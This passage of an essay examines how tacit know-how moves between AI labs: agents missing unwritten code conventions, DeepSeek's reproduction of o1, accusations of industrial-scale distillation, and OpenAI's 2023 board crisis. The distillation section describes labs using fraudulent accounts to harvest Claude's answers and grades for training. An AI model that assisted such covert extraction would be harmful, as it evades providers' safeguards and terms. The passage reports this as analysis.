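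Inside companies, the agents manage much shorter tasks than such tests imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 times longer than what OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's figure. Results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Real tasks are messier than test questions in many ways, and one may be that they depend on things nobody has written down.

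### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, gave a coding agent tasks in specialized software projects, and it succeeded 19.1 percent of the time. Giving it every piece of existing code that the correct solution relied on raised the success rate only to about 23 percent. Having the agent explore the project and summarize what it found added very little more.

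In one of their examples, a project wrapped every search query in a standard template, so the stored documents had to go into the same template or the search would compare unlike things. The developers knew this but had never written it down, and the agent left the template out. Its code ran without an error but failed every test, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that anything might be missing. This is another case of mismatched salience, like the short threads in Moscow.

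Jiang and colleagues then had the agent practice by rewriting existing functions whose contents they had removed. They showed it where its version behaved differently from the original, and it turned each difference into a note attached to the relevant code. Later agents received the note when they worked on that code. The success rate was 16.7 percent higher, in relative terms, than with the best rival method. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model well behind the current frontier, and newer models might need less help. For a successor, the method matters more than the score because the agent recovered unwritten conventions from working software without input from anyone who had built it, though it needed the original to check against.

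An AI that reads a program's code is less likely to recover the reasons behind the design than the design itself. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) reviews attempts to use AI to work out a program's architecture from its code. They mostly succeeded in finding the parts and the connections between them, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind the arrangement. Shaw also mentions that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to hire senior engineers back.

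### Logs, weights and understanding

When an AI agent runs an experiment, it can leave a more complete record than an engineer would. The company can save the agent's instructions, code, failed attempts and often its written reasoning. The agent produces this record as it works, whereas the OPT team had to stop to write its logbook. The agent's underlying model is also a kind of record. Unlike a retired weapons designer, it can be copied, stored as weights and run again years later. It would not remember its earlier projects, though, so a successor would need the logs as well as the weights.

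The agents are taking over some of the conversations through which newcomers used to learn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they now handle some troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and that staff are using the human-run support channels less. Each exchange with an agent puts into text an answer that an experienced colleague might have given aloud, but the two people lose a chance to work on the problem together.

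A complete record can exist without anybody understanding it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, call this "rootless explicit knowledge", results that people can check but nobody understands well enough to teach or extend. Their main example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. It was found in July 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model, and a short calculation confirms it. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation to make it easier to understand. He has observed that people who get such results from AI often cannot answer questions about them, and that these results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations.

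The same could happen with a training method. If an agent found a combination of settings that worked, and the staff adopted it because the scores went up, the method would be fully written down, but nobody could say when it would fail. It could not be lost with the staff, so in that respect AI research makes uninvention harder. But a successor who had trouble with it would have no expert to consult and may have only the better score to go on, whereas a mathematician would at least have a proof to study.

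Collins doubts that language models can replace the expert community. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argued that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. The models get their values afterwards, from the people who correct them, which in his view helps to explain why they produced fabrications as fluently as facts. He allowed that better technology might give them the equivalent of an upbringing. His argument applies most directly to the decisions that OpenAI says its people still make about which results to trust and which problems are worth the effort. It applies much less to the debugging and ablations that fill most of a training team's day, where a score shows whether a run is an improvement.

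Junior researchers have also acquired their judgment by doing those routine tasks. Chuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI assistance understood it less well than those who learned it without. Los Alamos had trouble training new designers once there were no more tests to work on. An AI laboratory still has plenty of experiments, but if agents run most of them, its next generation of research leaders may have far more experience watching training runs than fixing ones that go wrong.

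## How AI capability has moved between companies

Competition between AI companies resembles Collins's laser study on a larger scale. One company shows that something can be done, and others, with varying amounts of contact with the first, do it later. Collins could ask the scientists at each laboratory whom they had visited, but outsiders have to infer the contact between AI companies from published papers, staff moves and accusations.

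### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that the results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals therefore learned that such a model could be built and got a hint about how to build one.

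The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model of similar ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the same figure for how far R1 trailed the best public closed models. There is no public evidence that anyone carried the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

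DeepSeek had to find out which kind of reinforcement learning worked. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither had worked for it. It succeeded with a simpler method. It gave its existing model, V3, problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer in the right format.

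The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. Each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with a positive advantage. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 71 percent on a hard mathematics competition.

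DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. It also had a strong base model and the engineers who had built it. Much of the preparation for R1 therefore came before the 130 days. Mistakes were also inexpensive. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, not counting the base model. In a footnote to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cites an estimate that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

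### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper that described what had failed as well as what had worked, but not the training code or data. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had used the same approach to teach a small model to check its own work on a number puzzle, for less than $30. Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce the whole training process.

Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described DAPO, its own version of the training method. When the team first applied GRPO to a model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 30 percent on the mathematics competition, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported from the same starting model. The team had to make several changes to the algorithm to reach 50 percent, and it published those changes.

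A capable team that had DeepSeek's algorithm initially got less than two-thirds of the published score. This is one of the few cases where we can measure how much a paper's omissions matter. The score doesn't show whether DeepSeek held something back or thought it too obvious to mention. The team closed the gap in less than two months.

There are other cases like R1. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, and that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Ho compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one man showed it was possible.

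### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is another way to copy at a distance. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1. On the mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

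Distillation transfers an ability without the know-how that produced it. A company that trains its model on a rival model's answers to programming questions gets a model that programs better, but it doesn't learn how the rival chose its data or fixed a failing training run. Epoch AI adds that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a company that distills still has to build the training tasks and run the training itself.

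In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs, against its terms of service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of Congress in the same month.

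One of the alleged techniques could transfer something closer to judgment. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in DeepSeek's own training. A rival that collects enough of a model's grades can train its own model to favor the same kinds of answers, even if the original developer never fully spelled out what makes one answer score higher than another.

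The accusations became official in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

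### How the accused companies answered

The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The team said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used for the base model might have contained some.

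Moonshot's staff replied more directly. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes an employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 15. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he wrote sarcastically. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that a company representative attributed K3's progress to original changes in the model's architecture.

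China's commerce ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the claims groundless. It said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026).

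Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, since nobody trains a model of that size in two weeks. It is a weaker argument against the narrower charge that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, which can be short. Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian says. Raschka counts Fable 5 as available from June 9, which would have given Moonshot five weeks.

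The American case also has weaknesses. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek was responsible for less than 1 percent of the exchanges with Claude, so distilling Claude is unlikely to explain how DeepSeek caught up, which is the most famous case of a company doing so. OpenAI's models may have mattered more to DeepSeek.

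Anthropic's claim that the exchanges took place is fairly credible because it had the logs. The logs don't establish how much the exchanges helped, and Anthropic also wanted to persuade the government to keep its controls on chip exports. Epoch AI reviewed the patchy evidence and guessed that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

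Events later in 2026 did not settle whether Chinese companies had depended on distillation. They released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses, and some observers concluded that they had depended on it, although two months is an ordinary gap between flagship models. Then, on October 24, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 presented the launch as proof that they hadn't, but Moonshot could have trained the model on answers it had collected earlier.

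### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures the lag of open-weight models with an index that combines many tests. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

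The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Moonshot had already been offering the model to customers for about eleven days while choosing to hold back the weights, so it had publicly matched Fable 5.1 in under eight weeks.

The lag also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two slightly older open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

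Public tests may understate how far followers lag behind. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and distillation may add to this distortion by concentrating on the skills that rivals advertise. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

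Across general tests, though, the lag has been fairly stable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

### An upper limit on protection

If a follower matches a leader's public model 90 days after its release, the leader's unwritten skill and secrets protected its position for at most 90 days after that release. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the delay has nothing to do with know-how. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to complete a training run.

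The follower may have spent longer learning than the time between the leader's release and its own. DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning before o1 appeared. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which the company had released in July. A team that started from nothing on the day of the leader's release would have taken far longer than either company.

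The dates also start too late to capture a leader's full advantage. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If OpenAI had a working version of o1 for several months before announcing it, secrecy also protected its lead during those months. The announcement then showed competitors that such a model was feasible.

A shortage of computing power also lengthens the lag. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. If that is right, the Chinese companies' delay is even weaker evidence that they lack know-how. But outsiders cannot be sure which chips a rival has. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according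 to TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026).

Published methods, leaks, distillation and staff moves shorten the lag. In early 2023, for instance, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model within about a week of its release to researchers, and hobbyists were soon improving copies of it. A leading company could close some of these routes by publishing nothing or, as Epoch AI suggests, by keeping its best models for itself and selected customers. Past lags would then be a poor guide to how long its know-how would protect it.

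### Companies founded by departing staff

The followers described so far mostly worked from outside the leading companies. Other companies began by bringing in people who had already done the work, and the table lists four of these companies. Most of the rankings come from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two unnamed models.

| Team | Started | Source of its experience | Independent ranking | Time from start |
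|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Seven founders from OpenAI | First on Chatbot Arena, March 2024 | About 3 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | Twelve founders, several from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | First on Chatbot Arena, February 2025 | About 2 years |
| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | Most of the staff of Inflection AI | Thirteenth on Chatbot Arena, August 2025 | 17 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | More than 50 recruits, many from rivals | Close behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index, April 2026 | About 10 months |

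Anthropic's founders had as much relevant experience as anyone. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research; the lead author of the GPT-3 paper; and two authors of OpenAI's work on predicting the performance of large training runs from small ones. By December 2021, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, the company was reporting experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters. Meta's OPT team, working from publications, produced a model the size of GPT-3, more than three times as large as Anthropic's, about two years after the paper.

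Judging by these dates alone, the founders' experience saved them little time. But during those months Anthropic also had to raise money, find chips and write its own software, while Meta already had all three. The founders' experience may have mattered more later, since Anthropic, unlike Meta, went on to take the lead.

xAI started from nothing only in the sense that it had no computers or code. It announced its first model in November 2023 and said it had developed it in four months. By xAI's own tests the model beat GPT-3.5, by then a year old, but not GPT-4. xAI reached first place only after it had built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs, so its rise owes at least as much to money and construction as to the skill of its founders.

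### Meta's recruits

Meta comes closest to a case where the people changed and most other things stayed the same. It had plenty of chips, years of experience and an open literature when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was disappointing. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg's first announcement named eleven other recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of whom had worked on OpenAI's o1 model. By August Meta had hired more than 50 people. At least two of them went back to OpenAI within weeks.

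The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. The release put Meta back near the front, but the company hasn't taken the lead. Franzen reports that in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above Meta's newer model, Muse Wonder, on Artificial Analysis's index. K3.1 Pro was fourth, so Muse Wonder was fifth at best, sixteen months after the hiring began.

The recruits probably helped, because Meta improved its position sharply in ten months, after more than two years of releasing Llama models. They don't explain all of the improvement, since Wang's group also got a larger budget and a new management structure. But Meta still ranked only fifth with 50 of the most sought-after researchers in the field, which suggests that know-how doesn't belong only to individuals.

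Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought that Meta already had "wonderful talent and resources" but was still looking for a way of working that made full use of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between personal and communal knowledge would predict this difficulty for recruits drawn from several companies. Google also struggled with this, although its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models. Lambert judged that it took longer than the other leading companies to get its organization right, after several restructurings and muddled launches.

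### What people may take with them

Employees who leave a company may not legally take confidential files, but they may take their tacit knowledge, including skill and judgment. California, where most of these companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A company can therefore sue over a stolen document, but it can do little to keep a competitor from hiring the person who knows why the document matters.

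xAI tried to show that OpenAI had crossed this line. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its staff in order to get its source code and its methods for building data centers quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had accused former employees of taking secrets without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or used what they took. A company in xAI's position faces a general difficulty: if a rival improves after hiring its engineers, a court cannot easily tell whether they brought files or merely experience.

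### When the people leave and the files stay

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and it raised about $1.5 billion. On March 7, 2024, the company announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the computing power. Twelve days later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the roughly 70 staff followed. OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft four months earlier.

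Inflection had been one of a handful of companies near the frontier. Although it kept its weights, code and records, under a new chief executive it turned to adapting models for businesses and soon gave up competing to build the next generation. However, it had struggled to find a profitable product, and a company that doubts it can afford the next model may stop for that reason alone.

Microsoft hired the team from Inflection, licensed Inflection's models, and had far more money than Inflection ever had. It still took 17 months to show a large model of its own, which reached only thirteenth place. The team may have needed that long to rebuild its tools and habits inside a much bigger company. Microsoft was also in no hurry because it could already use OpenAI's models, and its contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train.

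## OpenAI in November 2023: when the staff hold the know-how

Four months before most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to do the same after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within five days of the dismissal. The directors had the legal power to run the company, but the staff knew how to build its models, so the episode is a rare test of how useful legal control is without that know-how.

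### The board's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors or the staff.

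Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, though it could block some decisions. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. One of the documents, a 2019 memo, describes Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. The board therefore probably needed Microsoft's consent to merge or close OpenAI, but not to replace Altman.

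### Five days

Sutskever had given the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." The four of them voted unanimously to dismiss him, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. They told him at noon on Friday, November 17, and said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, had learned of the decision the night before. She told Microsoft 10 or 15 minutes before Altman was told. By the end of the day Brockman had resigned, as had the head of research and a handful of other researchers.

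On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. The merger would have given the board a replacement team led by people who had once built OpenAI's models.

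On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

In a letter released on Monday, staff wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. They added that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed at the time of the first reports. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, which left the three outside directors without his support.

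They gave way on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. During the negotiations, Altman had texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but that the board could have ignored him.

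### Why the threat worked

Signing the letter did not commit anyone to leaving, and only a few people had resigned. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many employees would have left.

But the directors had to take the threat seriously once the staff had somewhere to go. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible and "changed the calculus for us." The letter alleged that the board had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, and Sutskever later testified that Toner had told the executives something to that effect. The nonprofit's purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity,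 and that purpose could survive the company's failure. If the staff had scattered, they would have kept their personal skills but lost much of what they knew as a team. A board worried about safety might have accepted that. But Microsoft offered to move the team intact to a company where the board had no authority, so the directors could have destroyed OpenAI without stopping its work.

Know-how helps to explain why the board needed to keep the staff, but not why 747 people signed. Money was probably one reason. Microsoft estimated that hiring everyone would cost about $25 billion, including the shares they had not yet fully earned. That averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the real holdings must have varied widely. The shares would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed, so bringing Altman back protected them. If the staff knew that Microsoft was willing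 to make up the loss, they also risked less by threatening to leave.

Another reason was loyalty, though not always to Altman. The Guardian reported that employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people," a claim about one another. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati pressed for Altman's return while she was interim chief executive. Yet she later testified that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

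The directors also explained themselves badly. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from them, and Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If the board had explained itself better, enough staff might have stayed to run the company, even though their knowledge would have been just as hard to replace.

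Most of these witnesses had something to protect. Microsoft and OpenAI were defending themselves against Musk's claims, which the judge eventually dismissed, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Toner was defending her own decision, and Musk's lawyers had chosen many of the documents. But Toner and Nadella, who had opposed each other in 2023, both testified that they had taken the prospect of a mass departure seriously.

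Microsoft's behavior is the best evidence that the know-how itself mattered. It already had a license to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used, but it still prepared to spend $25 billion on the people. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* quotes Nadella boasting in 2023, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." However, part of the $25 billion would have paid for keeping the staff away from rivals, so the sum is not a price for unwritten knowledge alone. Nadella thought the worst outcome was that "all these people leave and they go to our competition."

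### What the board would have kept

If everyone who signed had left, the board would have had 23 employees and nearly all of OpenAI's files. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each asset would have helped those who remained to use, maintain, copy and improve the technology.

| Asset | Ability it would have preserved | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Using GPT-4 | Indefinitely, but ahead of rivals for only about four months |
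| Code | Using the service, and maintaining it with new engineers | Probably weeks without experienced staff, longer with them |
| Data and records | Copying GPT-4, once a new team had learned to read them | Years, with less value as methods changed |
| Contracts | Paying for the other abilities | As long as customers and Microsoft stayed |
| Computers | All four, but they belonged to Microsoft | As long as Microsoft supplied them |

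The four months end in March 2024, when an Anthropic model overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. A board that could only run its existing model would have had the second-best product by then.

None of these assets would have long preserved the ability to make the next model. A new team could have learned from the records what OpenAI had done and perhaps which experiments had failed, but the board would first have had to hire that team. Meta's recruits later took about ten months to produce a competitive model, even with Meta's resources, so OpenAI's board could hardly have expected to recover faster. Inflection kept its files but soon stopped trying to make competitive models.

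The board was also in a weaker position than an ordinary owner whose staff walk out, because Microsoft, which had offered to hire the staff, also supplied OpenAI's computers. Microsoft already sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so its engineers knew how to run them. It could have kept serving the models to customers while OpenAI's former staff worked on a successor. The board's remaining advantage would have been its legal rights over the technology, but Microsoft had a license to much of it.

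### A license to confidential methods

Nadella had seen the danger of relying on another company's staff. He testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted access to the technology while Microsoft built its own knowledge. The two companies tried to manage this dependency by contract.

Microsoft (2025) set out the terms it agreed with OpenAI that October. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems," would last through 2030 or until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

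Research also covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It did not cover model architecture, weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft could use under its other rights. The published list does not mention training data or the code for the main training run. Lockwood, who summarized the agreement, found the line between the two categories unclear.

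It is also unclear whether Microsoft still has the research rights. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that their intellectual property arrangements had not changed, but they amended the agreement in April. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and did not mention the confidential methods. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) concluded that the companies had dropped AGI as a trigger, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. If he is right, the research rights either no longer end when AGI is reached or no longer exist.

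A license like this works well for secrets. OpenAI can hand over a description of a training method, the code and the results, and Microsoft can legally use them. The files would spare Microsoft many failed experiments. But permission to use a method doesn't include the skill to use it well. Microsoft's engineers might read that OpenAI had changed a setting halfway through a run and still not know what had worried the people who changed it, or what they would have tried next.

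A court can order a company to deliver documents, but it would struggle to make anyone teach well. The license also depends on OpenAI's staff continuing to invent things. If they had all left in November 2023, OpenAI would have had no new methods to share. This would hardly have mattered to Microsoft if they had gone there, because it would have had both the old files and the people who understood them. If they had gone to Google instead, Microsoft would have had rights to methods that soon went out of date.

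An earlier agreement had a provision better suited to transferring tacit knowledge. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. They could learn by working beside OpenAI's staff, as the Glasgow physicists had with Checkhov. How much they could learn about training models depends on where they worked, and MLex describes their job as helping to develop products. The testimony establishes that Microsoft had this right, but not how many people it sent or what knowledge they brought back.

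Microsoft has since started releasing advanced models of its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported on the first of these in June, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported on more in November. These models are weak evidence that the contract transferred know-how, because Microsoft also had the team from Inflection, far more money, and permission since October 2025 to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

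### Leaving as a check on the people in charge

The staff's ability to leave limits what any legal controller of an AI company can do, and it works equally well against a cautious controller and a reckless one. It could be a valuable safeguard. If an owner ordered engineers to remove a model's protections or help rig an election, they could refuse together and would be hard to replace. In 2023, though, the staff used the same power against a board that existed partly to restrain the company.

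It also depends on another company's money. OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue their work elsewhere because Microsoft had the computers for it, which very few companies do. Such a company can gain influence in return, as Microsoft did when its executives commented on OpenAI's future directors. Staff who want to stop the work altogether don't need a new employer with the computers to continue it, but they would have to give up their shares without anyone offering to compensate them.

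The threat of a walkout may be weaker now than in 2023, because AI agents do much of the routine research. A controller who kept the agents and a small group of experienced people could probably survive a walkout that would have ruined OpenAI then. That would make it easier for a cautious board to stand firm, but also for a reckless owner to ignore objections. The nonprofit's board still has legal control of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, according to Taylor's testimony.

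### From indispensable to in charge

People who defend an incumbent team often move from the fact that nobody else can do the work to the conclusion that the team should stay in control. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Someone competent has to run the technology.
2. Only the incumbent team is competent to run it.
3. The team will run it only if it stays in charge.
4. So the team should stay in charge.

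Without the third premise, the first two support only keeping the team employed. The American government badly needed its few experienced weapons designers and had good reason to consult them about whether a weapon would work, but their knowledge gave them no right to decide when the country would use it. Similarly, an AI company's engineers may be the only people who can say whether a model is ready, but someone else may still be entitled to decide whether to release it.

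The second premise can be true because of the team's own choices. People who never write down their reasons, or who keep the interesting decisions for themselves, become harder to replace every year. This can happen unintentionally, since busy experts tend to put off documentation. There is no evidence that OpenAI's staff withheld knowledge to protect their jobs. But if a team is indispensable because of avoidable neglect, it has a weak claim to be rewarded for that, and its overseers have good reason to insist on records and trained deputies.

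### Cohen's reply to the talented

The third premise also depends on the team, since it describes what the team will choose to do. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen examined an argument with the same structure in his lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, published in 1992. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of the cut argued that the inequality was justified because talented people would work harder if they kept more of their pay, and this would make even the poorest better off.

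Cohen asked what happens when the talented themselves make this argument to the poor. He compared them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend of the family could give the same advice in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot use it to justify himself, because he makes the second step true. Cohen thought the talented are in a similar position if they could work just as hard for less money and choose not to. They owe the poor a justification for that choice, and they cannot give one by predicting that they will choose that way.

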